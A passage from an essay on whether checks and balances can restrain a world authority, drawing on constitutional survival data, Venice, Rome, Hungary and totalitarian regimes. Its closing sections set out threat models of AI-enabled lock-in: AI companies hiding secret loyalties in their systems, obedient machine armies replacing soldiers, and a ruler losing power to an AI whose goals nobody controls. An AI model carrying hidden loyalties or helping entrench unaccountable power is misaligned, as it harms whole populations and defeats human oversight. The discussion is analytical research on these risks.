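| Only B | 5, 4 | 5, 7 |
| Neither | 5, 5 | 5, 8 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each does best by doing what the other does. They keep 7 points each if both resist, but a group that resists alone ends up with 4, so a group that doubts the other will resist will give in and keep 5. The ruler can rob both groups as long as neither expects the other to resist.

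Robbing only A is safer for the ruler. B now gets 8 points by staying quiet and 7 by resisting, whatever A does. A sees this, expects to stand alone, and stays quiet too. The ruler can give B even more reason to stay quiet by handing it one of the 3 points he took from A.

B has a reason to help A only if it thinks about the future. Suppose A is ready to resist, and B expects that a ruler who gets away with robbing A may rob B next. B loses 1 point now by resisting but could avoid losing 3 later, so resisting is worthwhile if the chance of a later attack is above one in three. If resisting also means giving up the 1-point bribe, the chance has to be above two in three.

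In Weingast's account, limits on a ruler last when he sees respecting them as in his own interest, because he expects enough people to resist if he doesn't. People can coordinate that resistance only if they agree on what counts as a violation. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, argue that a written constitution helps by defining violations in advance, which makes each person more confident that others will join in. They expect elites to enforce it more than ordinary citizens do. In a large population, people are also tempted to stay at home, since they can enjoy the freedom that others win without taking any risk themselves.

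Precise rules are easier to enforce this way than vague ones. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Within hours, legislators got past the troops around the building and voted 190 to 0 to demand that he lift it. Those voting included 18 members of his own party, and he backed down.

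Rulers sometimes accept checks for selfish reasons. A leader seeking power must promise his supporters rewards, but once he has won, he is tempted to cheat them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models this problem to explain why a leader may benefit from a court or council where his supporters can learn of one another's grievances and abandon him together. Without one, he could cheat them one at a time, so few would risk backing him. However, such a council protects only the people whose support he needs.

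A world ruler would have many more groups to play off against one another, and they would share fewer languages, newspapers and loyalties than the citizens of one country. Such a ruler would still need some people's support, at least until machines could replace them.

### How long do written constitutions last?

Elkins and colleagues collected the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted a constitution as ended if a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following that constitution's amendment rules. Governments had replaced 518 of the 792 constitutions and suspended 82. The other 192 were still in force.

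The average lifespan was 17 years. Half of constitutions were expected to end by age 18, and only 19% to reach 50. (The three scholars' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives the midpoint as 19 years.) Losing half in 18 years means that about 3.8% fail each year, and at that rate a constitution has a 2% chance of lasting a century. Only 14 of about 900 had done so by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

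The risk that a constitution would be replaced peaked at around age 10 and again at around 35, and began to settle only near 50. Even after that, constitutions could still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

However, the 3.8% is a poor estimate of how often good government breaks down, because freedom can be lost under an unchanged constitution and can survive the end of one. Chile amended the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had written, then returned to democracy under it. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions, most of them under authoritarian governments.

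Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. These chances are equivalent to failure rates of about 0.7% and 4% a year. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could reinterpret them and, in democracies, if the public or an elected convention had approved them.

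But a ruler can also use easy amendment to remove the limits on his power. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote a new one. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so they could run again. Vargas's case counts as a constitutional failure and the later ones as survivals, although each president removed the limit on his re-election. A world constitution might do better with two procedures, an easy one for most changes and a much harder one for changes to term limits, elections or the courts.

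Even a term limit that presidents obey may not stop power from concentrating. Mexico has kept its presidents to a single term since the 1930s, yet one party held the presidency until 2000.

### Democracies and empires

The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied how long democracies lasted between 1950 and 1990. They counted a country as democratic if it filled its main offices through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. Democracies in countries with incomes below $1,000 per person, in 1985 dollars, had an expected lifespan of about 8.5 years. With incomes between $4,000 and $6,000, the expected lifespan was about a century. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was around the time of its 1976 coup.

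This is the most encouraging historical evidence for divided power, but it covers only 736 country-years of rich democracy, nearly all of them during the Cold War. If the true failure rate were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no failures in that many years. At that rate, a democracy would have less than a 2% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Old democracies fail less often than young ones, but an individual democracy may not become safer as it ages. The political scientist Milan Svolik has argued that some democracies are consolidated and face very little risk, while others remain fragile. Suppose half of new democracies have a 5% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 50 years, most of the fragile ones will have failed, and the average annual risk among the survivors will have fallen from about 2.6% to 0.5%, although no country's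 own risk has changed. Svolik later found that the risk of a military coup drops sharply after about two decades of democracy, but he found no such drop in the risk that an elected leader will end democracy.

Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires he studied lasted about 220 years on average, which is a failure rate of roughly 0.45% a year. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 analysis led by Marten Scheffer, found instead that the risk rose with age at first. Even so, the risk rises much less steeply for states than for people. According to Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so it rises about a thousandfold over an adult life.

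Scheffer and his colleagues think that droughts and invasions are often only triggers, and that a state's internal condition determines whether it survives them. According to a University of Exeter announcement, some societies lasted much longer after a crisis, but they had to reinvent themselves. This fits the finding that easily amended constitutions last longer, though neither result shows whether the survivors were well governed.

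| What lasted | What counts as the end | Record | Rough failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies in the poorest countries, 1950–1990 | Loss of competitive elections | 8.5 years expected | 12% |
| Written constitutions, 1789–2006 | Suspension or irregular replacement | Half end by age 18 | 3.8% |
| Constitutions that are easy to amend | Suspension or irregular replacement | 70% reach age 50 | 0.7% |
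| Arbesman's empires | Collapse or conquest | 220 years on average | 0.45% |
| Democracies in the richest countries, 1950–1990 | Loss of competitive elections | No failures in 736 country-years | 0 to 0.4% |

Rich democracies might fail at a rate as low as 0.01% a year, which would give each a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, we would need to observe about 30,000 country-years without a failure.

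### Venice

Venice is probably the best example of divided power that lasted. Its head of state, the doge, served for life, and several early doges tried to pass the office to their sons. The leading families responded by taking away most of the doge's power and making his election very hard to rig.

From 1268, Venice elected its doge in ten rounds. Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot, then reduced them to 9 by a second lot. Those 9 elected 40 people, who were reduced by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were reduced by lot to 9. The 9 elected 45, who were reduced by lot to 11. The 11 elected 41, who chose the doge with at least 25 votes.

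The draws made bribery difficult. The votes required large majorities, such as seven of the first nine electors, which favoured people whom several factions could accept. A faction with 40% of the Council had about a 2.5% chance of getting at least seven of those nine places, and one with 60% had a 23% chance, so even a majority usually had to bargain.

Each new doge of Venice swore an oath listing the limits on his power, and a committee could tighten them between reigns. He could not open foreign letters alone or leave the city without permission. After his death, inquisitors examined his conduct and could make his heirs pay for his offences. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to seize full power in 1355, the Council of Ten, a security committee whose members served for one year, had him beheaded. Venice also hired many of its land troops from outside and sent civilian officials to watch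 their commanders.

These checks mainly protected nobles from the doge and from one another. In 1297, the Great Council began to close its membership to new families, and seats became hereditary. The economists Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler argue that merchants who had grown rich from trade used their political power to shut out competitors. By the mid-sixteenth century, about 2,500 men could vote in a city of roughly 150,000 people, and Venice's subjects on the mainland had no say.

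The small size of this elite probably helped the system last. The nobles met regularly in one hall, knew one another and had similar interests, so a doge would have struggled to rob some of them without alarming the rest. A world authority could copy the drawing of lots and the committees, but billions of people could not meet in one hall to watch their rulers, and a small council that did so for them would itself need oversight.

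The Venetian republic ended on 12 May 1797, with Napoleon's army threatening the city. The Great Council's final meeting drew 537 members, fewer than the 600 its rules required, and 512 of them voted to give up power.

Venice's five centuries without a successful takeover from inside are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 400. Venice is also famous partly because it lasted, while most other self-governing cities in northern Italy fell to local strongmen. If 50 such cities had each faced a 1% risk every year, the chance that at least one survived for 500 years by luck alone would have been 28%.

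### Rome and the Catholic Church

The Roman Republic also lasted for nearly five centuries, and its formal checks were at least as strong. Two consuls shared the highest office for one year and could veto each other. Ten tribunes could block almost any official act. But by the first century BCE, many soldiers came from poor families and relied on their general to get them land when they retired.

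In 88 BCE, Lucius Sulla, one of the consuls, marched his army on Rome after his rivals took away his command of a military campaign. The historian Appian wrote that all but one of Sulla's senior officers deserted him. The ordinary soldiers followed him because they hoped to profit from the campaign if he regained command. They were in much the same position as group B when the ruler offers it a bribe.

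Augustus ended the Republic in 27 BCE but kept its offices. Romans continued to appoint consuls for more than five hundred years, and the Senate still met.

The Catholic Church has lasted far longer than Venice or the Roman Republic. It has had more than 260 popes, and since 1179 a new pope has needed the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals. Some successions have been disputed, and there were rival popes for four decades from 1378, but the papacy survived.

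The Catholic Church's long survival has not kept it from abusing its power. Church law allows no court to judge a pope, and the medieval popes whom Acton condemned used their authority to set up the Inquisition. In the twentieth century, bishops in several countries moved priests accused of sexually abusing children to new parishes instead of reporting them. Researchers at John Jay College found in 2004 that 10,667 people in the United States had made such accusations about abuse between 1950 and 2002. Some bishops were trying to protect the Church's reputation, so concern for the institution's survival made the abuse worse. Journalists, prosecutors and civil courts, all outside the Church, did much to expose it.

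### Elected leaders who dismantle checks

Generals used to be the main threat to democracy, but elected leaders now do much of the damage. They typically appoint loyal judges, pressure the media and change the election rules, one step at a time. Each step may be legal, or at least arguable, so citizens find it much harder to agree that the leader has gone too far than South Koreans did when their president declared martial law in 2024.

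Party loyalty makes agreement harder still. In 2020, Matthew Graham and Svolik found in experiments that only a small fraction of American voters would abandon their preferred candidate if that candidate acted undemocratically. Loyalty also weakens Madison's design. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes pointed out in 2006 that when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, its legislators may gain more from the president's success than from defending their own institution.

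Hungary is the clearest recent example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. According to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), he used it to rewrite the constitution and reshape the courts, state media and electoral system. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project, classifies Hungary as an autocracy from 2018. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, had fallen by 0.45 since 2009.

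In April 2026, Orbán lost an election and conceded. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that, with 98.9% of the votes counted, Péter Magyar's TISZA party had 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, while Orbán's coalition had 38% and 55 seats. The electoral system favors the winning party, so it helped TISZA as it had long helped Orbán's Fidesz.

Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections", and Hungary still met that definition because voters could remove their ruler, although it took them 16 years. V-Dem's experts instead measured whether elections were fair and whether anyone could restrain the government between them.

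DW (2026) reports that Magyar has promised to dismiss officials whom Orbán appointed and to restore checks and balances. He can do so because his two-thirds majority lets him amend the constitution, the same power Orbán used. To repair captured institutions, a leader may temporarily need more power than those institutions can restrain.

The United States alarms Nord and colleagues most. Its score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Their measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while their measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. They blame a Republican Congress for giving up its powers to a Republican president. V-Dem's experts reassess the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still used their assessment of the 2024 election. In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, as the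 law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. From January 2027, the majority in Congress will have partisan as well as institutional reasons to check the president.

### Is democracy really in decline?

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%) have since become autocracies. This percentage does not estimate the chance that a declining democracy will become an autocracy, because countries that recovered are no longer on the list, and most of the 13 that are still democracies had only recently begun to decline or joined the list.

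The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how researchers calculate the average. If every country counts equally, democracy in 2025 was back at its 1995 level, 10% below its peak. If countries are weighted by population, it was at its 1978 level, 30% below its peak, and India and the United States account for much of the fall. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated and its language inflated.

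Other critics question the data. V-Dem relies heavily on experts' judgments, and pessimistic experts might mark countries down. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They acknowledge that leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that only expert judgment can detect. This matters in cases like Hungary, where a government can win repeated elections because it is popular or because it has tilted the contest.

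Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for pessimism by surveying 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked half about democracy worldwide before asking about their own country, and reversed the order for the rest. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the experts asked about the world first rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

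The survey also asked about trends in local restaurants, and experts who had thought about world democracy first were significantly gloomier about these, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep their judgments about democracy separate. But the margin of error for the democracy question also includes an effect of 0.08, so the experiment can't rule out a bias of that size. Changing the order of a few questions is also a much weaker influence than years of bad news. The experts' actual scores are more reassuring, because they tracked the experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that V-Dem's experts were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts, although this comparison couldn't reveal a bias that all of them shared.

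The evidence that particular countries, such as Hungary, lost important checks on power is stronger than the evidence for any single global figure for decline. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg observes, in research summarised by Re: Russia, that today's declines are slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century. Slow change is harder to recognise, but it gives opponents more time to respond.

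Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of declines in democracy in the current wave have reversed, often around the first election after the decline began. Some recoveries are partial or temporary. Poland changed government in 2023 but is still below its 2015 level of democracy, and Zambia has begun to slip back.

Outside pressure can help repair a country's checks on power. The European Union has withheld about €17 billion from Hungary over concerns about the rule of law. To get the money, Magyar's government will have to undo much of what Orbán did, which gives Magyar a strong reason to restore limits on his own power. Nobody outside a world authority could offer its ruler a similar bargain.

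## Could a bad world authority ever be removed?

The European Union can withhold money from a Hungarian government because it is a separate power with its own budget. A bad singleton would face no such power, nor any of the other outside forces that Bostrom lists: competition, invasion, emigration, imported science and the example of better-run countries.

Several of these forces worked together against East Germany's government. About three million people left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep the rest in. In September 1989, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands more left that way, and the Wall opened two months later.

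### Losing the exit

Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, thinks leaving a country is in some ways a better check on its government than voting. One voter in a large election has almost no chance of changing the result, and so has little reason to study the issues. A family that emigrates decides which government it lives under, so it has good reason to learn about the alternatives. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, the family would have nowhere to go.

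Somin grants that a world government might make it easier to move by abolishing border controls. That would help people escape a bad provincial governor but not a bad world ruler, who could also bring the controls back. The Soviet Union used internal passports to restrict movement inside its borders. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would preserve some of the benefits of competition. But the societies would stay different only as long as the central government allowed it.

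Elections might still remove a bad world authority, even if people could not escape it by moving elsewhere. But Somin worries that a world democracy would eventually fail. Even if the risk were only 1% a year, it would more likely than not fail within a century. He expects the risk to be higher at first, because most of the world's people have lived under democracy only briefly or not at all.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

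A totalitarian regime tries to control every part of its subjects' lives. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether such regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck. Excerpts from the chapter on Econlib (2005) review the main cases. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years by defeating it in a world war. Stalin's successors killed far fewer of their own people than he had, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

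Caplan thinks foreign rivals also helped change the successors. A totalitarian state outlives its founder only if the next leaders are as committed as he was. A state that shuts out foreign influence falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets rising officials learn from abroad, they see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and some lose faith in their own system.

A world government would face no such dilemma, because it would have no rival to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to admire. New technology could also ease the problem of succession, by keeping a ruler alive for centuries or identifying heirs who would never question the regime. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

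North Korea shows that a repressive regime can survive succession even with a far richer and freer rival next door. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son. It has kept most North Koreans from seeing South Korea's wealth and freedom for themselves, but this isolation has left the economy far behind, as Caplan describes. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support help protect the regime from the consequences. A world regime could stagnate in the same way without needing such protection, because it would have no outside rivals.

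Caplan estimated an overall chance of 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib, 2008). His chapter shows how the figure would change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew at the time | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
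| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Genetic screening matters to Caplan because political attitudes are partly heritable. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggests that a regime might defend itself with genetic tests instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. Parents would want many different traits in their children, whereas a government might try to breed out dissent.

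Caplan says these numbers are guesses, but they show that his worry depends on how many countries there are. He puts the risk 250 times higher with one country than with as many as now. His numbers also imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance of emerging, since a 20% chance of a world state and a 25% risk under it would already account for his overall 5%. He fears that exaggerated alarm about other catastrophes could lead people to create a world state, and that uniting against those threats could be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

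### Would it soften or collapse by itself?

Stuart Armstrong is more hopeful about change within a dictatorship. In *Singleton*, he looks at regimes that changed from within, leaving out popular revolutions because a world tyranny with mass surveillance could probably prevent them. His examples include the fall of Robespierre in revolutionary France, the Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao, and Gorbachev's policy of openness. He tentatively concludes that dictatorships are not very stable and that societies do not naturally settle into them. He thinks regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent change, and unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. He describes this as an informal impression that needs systematic study.

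Armstrong and Caplan partly rely on the same cases. Stalin's successors did relax control, but they were competing with the West at the time. Armstrong wonders whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had not left in such large numbers. Still, some of the change probably would have happened without a foreign example. Stalin's colleagues had lived in fear of arrest, so they had their own reasons to end the terror after he died. A world ruler's subordinates would have the same motive if the ruler died and still had human subordinates.

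Immanuel Kant expected a world state to be more oppressive than ordinary states but less durable. He wrote in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a "soulless despotism" eventually decays into anarchy. In another passage, quoted in The National Interest's *Immanuel Kant and the Myth of Perpetual Peace*, he described a universal monarchy as a monster that swallows its neighbours and then "finally dissolves of itself".

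Some scholars think Kant opposed only a world state created by conquest. Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, disagrees, noting that Kant believed most states had begun in violence and could still improve. Fang reads Kant as fearing that even a voluntary world republic would lack two restraints on rulers.

The first is an informed public that criticises its government. People take less interest in decisions made far away, especially if they cannot see how those decisions affect them. Fang cites research that found people participate less in politics in larger communities. In a world state, only a few intellectuals might follow public affairs, and a ruler can safely disregard critics whom nobody listens to.

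The second check on despotism is foreign competition. Kant wrote that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". A state needs wealth to defend itself, and people produce little wealth without some freedom to trade and work as they like. They can then use that freedom to educate themselves and press for reform. A ruler with no enemies could take that freedom away without leaving the state open to attack.

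Kant expected a world despotism to begin because citizens would lose interest in politics and the ruler would face no rivals, and to end because the ruler could not enforce his laws over such distances. Satellites, cameras and computers have since made distance much less of a problem for governments. Fang accepts that technology can solve this problem but doubts that it would make people care more about distant politics. If Fang is right, technology has weakened Kant's reason for expecting a world despotism to collapse more than it has weakened his reasons for fearing one.

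### The test of Tokugawa Japan

Armstrong calls Tokugawa Japan the most obvious example of an isolated society. The Tokugawa shoguns, or military rulers, held power from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, and by 1641 the only Europeans allowed to trade were a few Dutch merchants on a small island at Nagasaki. The shoguns controlled more than 200 regional lords partly by making them spend alternate years in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns in this period, which would have been reckless with armed rivals close by.

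Japan's regime held for two and a half centuries despite famines and a great many peasant revolts, where Kant might have predicted a fall into anarchy. Armstrong's view fits a little better, because the shoguns came to rely more on administration and less on force, and in 1720 one of them relaxed a ban on foreign books. But ordinary people never gained a say in government, and Christianity was still illegal when the regime ended.

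The decisive shock came from abroad in 1853, when an American fleet arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government hurried to rearm but gave in, and lost much of its authority by doing so. Fifteen years later, the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, which had bought Western weapons, led the forces that overthrew it. This case is closest to Caplan's view, because isolation helped preserve the regime until outsiders ended that isolation.

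But Tokugawa Japan was very different from a singleton. It always had some foreign trade, its shoguns could not watch everyone, and the regional lords kept their own armies and taxes, which gave rebels a base inside the country. Luck may also have played a part. If the regime had faced a 1% chance each year of an overthrow from within, it would still have had an 8% chance of surviving the 250 years before the fleet arrived. Armstrong accepts that none of the historical cases fits well, since he would ideally study a large, isolated and recent democracy, and there has never been one.

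### How AI could lock a regime in

The shoguns, like all rulers so far, depended on people who grew old, died and changed their minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could end that dependence. They say that an institution that already had uncontested military and economic power, and wanted to keep it, could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, by preserving the goal exactly, using AI to carry it out and preventing anyone from interfering.

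The founders of past regimes could leave only written instructions and followers who might misread them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. With AGI, founders could spend years teaching their aims to an artificial mind, going through many difficult cases, and leave it behind to answer questions. Keeping several copies would guard against decay. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. Engineers already have much more efficient methods.

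The institution would then need AI that carried out the stored goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be easier for a dominant institution. Such an institution would not need AI much smarter than people, and it could test each system slowly and thoroughly and ban faster systems that it trusted less. Developers might be able to build an AI that wanted only one thing, whereas human officials want survival, status and sex as well as whatever their employer wants.

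Even a loyal AI would have to keep learning, and something it learned might change its goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI whenever a hard question came up. It could brief several fresh copies in different ways and compare their answers to see whether the order of the arguments had affected them. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If one argument kept changing the copies' minds, a very cautious institution could ban it, or even stop all philosophy and technological progress.

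The third part of the argument is that the institution could protect itself from disasters and enemies. If it kept copies of its data and machines on every continent, only a global disaster could destroy them all. The worst worldwide effects of large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions come from dust that blocks sunlight, and nuclear-powered machines could survive that. Human enemies would have to build a weapon of mass destruction, gather a rival force or escape into space, so the institution would need to watch for all three.

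At the extreme, the authority could assign a human-level AI to watch each person all day, though less intensive surveillance would probably be enough. In 2022, renting enough computing power to roughly match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. For eight billion people, that would have come to $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the annual cost after 20 years would be $7 trillion, which a much richer world could afford.

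*AGI and Lock-in* also goes through the reasons that past governments fell or changed direction, and explains how AGI might remove each one.

| Source of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century | A world authority would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course | Medicine might stop rulers from ageing, and an AI could pursue a dead ruler's goals |
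| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | No new technology would help a weak group enough to overtake a dominant one |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or officials join a coup, or allow one | Loyal machines would replace them and outnumber everyone else |

AGI would not remove foreign rivals by itself, so their absence depends on a world authority already existing. Experts also disagree about how much ageing matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in some other way first.

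This may understate the effect of removing several causes together. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying. He would rule for about 10 years on average. Without the risk of death he would rule for 12.5 years, and without the risk of overthrow for 50. With neither risk, his rule would never end in this simple model. Longer lives have therefore made little difference to how long dictators rule when they are likely to be overthrown, but could make a very large difference if that risk were removed.

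### Rulers who no longer need people

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce the wealth he taxes, and any of them may refuse. During the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the plot collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist more quietly, by delaying an order, leaking it to the press or carrying it out badly.

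Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she thinks AI could end this restraint. People's ability to work gives them bargaining power, and nobody can take that ability from them. A government can lock up an engineer, but it can't use her skill without her cooperation. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a huge company needs many willing people, which limits how extreme their plans can be. If AI could do all the work, a small group could carry out plans that nearly everyone else found abhorrent.

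The more people an illegal order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will block it. Suppose an order has to pass through 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The order gets through only 12% of the time. If machines that always obey replace 18 of the officers, it gets through 81% of the time. In Weingast's model of how citizens restrain a ruler, the ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. A ruler with a loyal machine army would need neither, so he could rob both even if they resisted together.

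AI would also make it easier to turn money into power. A billionaire who wants a larger workforce today has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to coordinate. Raising and educating a new worker takes about two decades. Copying an AI system takes only money and computers, so people who were already rich could add workers much faster than anyone else and use them to become richer.

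Hadshar describes two ways somebody could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that government and military AI be loyal to him instead of to the law, and later cancel an election. Or the head of an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in its systems, which would pass it on to each new generation they helped build. If governments came to depend on those systems, the company's head could eventually take control of those governments.

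Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In another of Hadshar's scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of biased AI. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the most generous payments, while a few wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment. Voters can still remove the government, but doing so no longer changes who holds power.

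Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, objected that earlier waves of automation also enriched a few people, and that existing checks should stop anything so extreme. Hadshar agreed that her prediction goes far beyond anything before, and said she would not expect extreme concentration if AI stopped improving. But earlier machines replaced only some kinds of work, so factory owners still needed workers, who could strike. Hadshar also worries that people may not understand what is happening in time to use the existing checks, either because technology is changing too fast or because powerful people are deliberately spreading confusion.

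### What could go wrong for the tyrant

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI to avoid disloyalty could lose power to it if developers never learn to control an AI's goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the result would more likely be rule by AI than a return to ordinary human politics. Losing the ruler in this way might therefore leave his subjects no freer.

Using the same AI everywhere would also create a common weakness. The calculations about backup copies assume that errors are independent, which is reasonable for faulty memory chips but not for an attack that works on every copy. Anyone who found a way to corrupt one AI guard might be able to corrupt them all. Human soldiers are less obedient, but they do not all make the same mistake at once. The three researchers say that cybersecurity is what makes them most uncertain about how much control a dominant institution would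 need, since a hack might do more damage if power were centralised. An institution could use several kinds of AI, but they might then disagree about what its founders had wanted.

They also admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Perhaps any mind that thinks hard enough about ethics ends up with similar values. If so, an open-minded tyranny would not remain a tyranny, whatever its founder wanted. But the institution could protect its founder's goals by refusing to think about ethics, as some human regimes have done. This would make it less inventive, but that matters less for a ruler with no competitors.

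Political obstacles may be harder to overcome. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be possible, not how likely it is, and it starts from an institution that already dominates the world. No totalitarian regime has come close to that. An article by 80,000 Hours on permanent totalitarianism points out that such a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself. Other countries would resist because they would all have a great deal to lose. The article's rough estimate of the risk over the next century is below 1%. This includes a guess that a dictator who tried to make his rule permanent, once the technology existed, would have a 5% chance of success.

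That estimate is closer to Caplan's 5% than it may look, because Caplan was considering a thousand years. If the risk were the same in every century, his figure would be about 0.5% per century. Both estimates also include the many futures in which no world authority ever forms. Somin guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the following century or two would be far below 50%. None of these estimates rests on much data, and the low ones depend on people resisting while they still can.

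It may be hard to tell when the time to remove a bad regime is running out. The regime could begin with only enough security to last a few decades, and use that time to develop more reliable AI to replace more of its soldiers and officials. It would not have to decide at the start which values to make permanent. For many years, a general strike or a mutiny might still bring it down. The regime would depend on fewer people each year, but life might feel much the same from one year to the next, and no day would stand out as the last chance to act.

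## What would be lost even if the ruler stayed good?

Suppose that nobody can remove the rulers of a world authority, but they stay kind and competent for a thousand years, prevent every catastrophe, and interfere with people only when they have a good reason. People's freedom would still depend on the rulers' goodwill, and even well-meaning rulers could keep the whole world living by a mistaken moral belief.

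### The slave of a kind master

A Roman slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased, but the Romans still counted him as unfree because he had a master. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom on this idea. He calls this kind of freedom non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that person never uses it badly.

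Pettit develops the theory from a comparison by Isaiah Berlin, who likened a free choice to a set of open doors. Berlin thought that closing any door makes a person less free, even one he doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. If the doorkeeper leaves them all open, people can go where they want, but only because he lets them. If open doors were enough for freedom, a slave could free himself by flattering his master until the master stopped interfering.

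Pettit judges whether people are free in this sense by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He applies this test to basic liberties such as speech, religion, association and choice of work. Because the test concerns power rather than feelings, even contented subjects of a kind world ruler would fail it if he could take those liberties away.

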